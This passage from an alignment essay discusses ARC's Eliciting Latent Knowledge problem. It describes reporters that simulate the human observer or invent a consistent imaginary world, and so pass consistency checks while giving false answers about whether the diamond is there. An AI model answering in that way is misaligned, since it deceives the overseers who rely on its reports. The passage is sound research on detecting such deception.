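The most serious difficulty is ARC's original one, a reporter that simulates the person watching the camera. In ARC's thought experiment, that person also reasons with a network of linked probabilities, which obeys the law of total probability exactly, so a perfect simulation would pass every consistency test of this kind. ARC's review of proposed solutions describes another reporter that is just as hard to detect, one that picks a complete imaginary world that fits the footage and answers every question as if that world were real. For the Scientist AI to do better, its data must separate "the diamond is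 on the pedestal" from "a careful person would conclude that the diamond is there", even when no person could tell the difference. If the Predictor has learned the second meaning for the first statement, the direct answer and the average can agree perfectly even when the diamond is not there.
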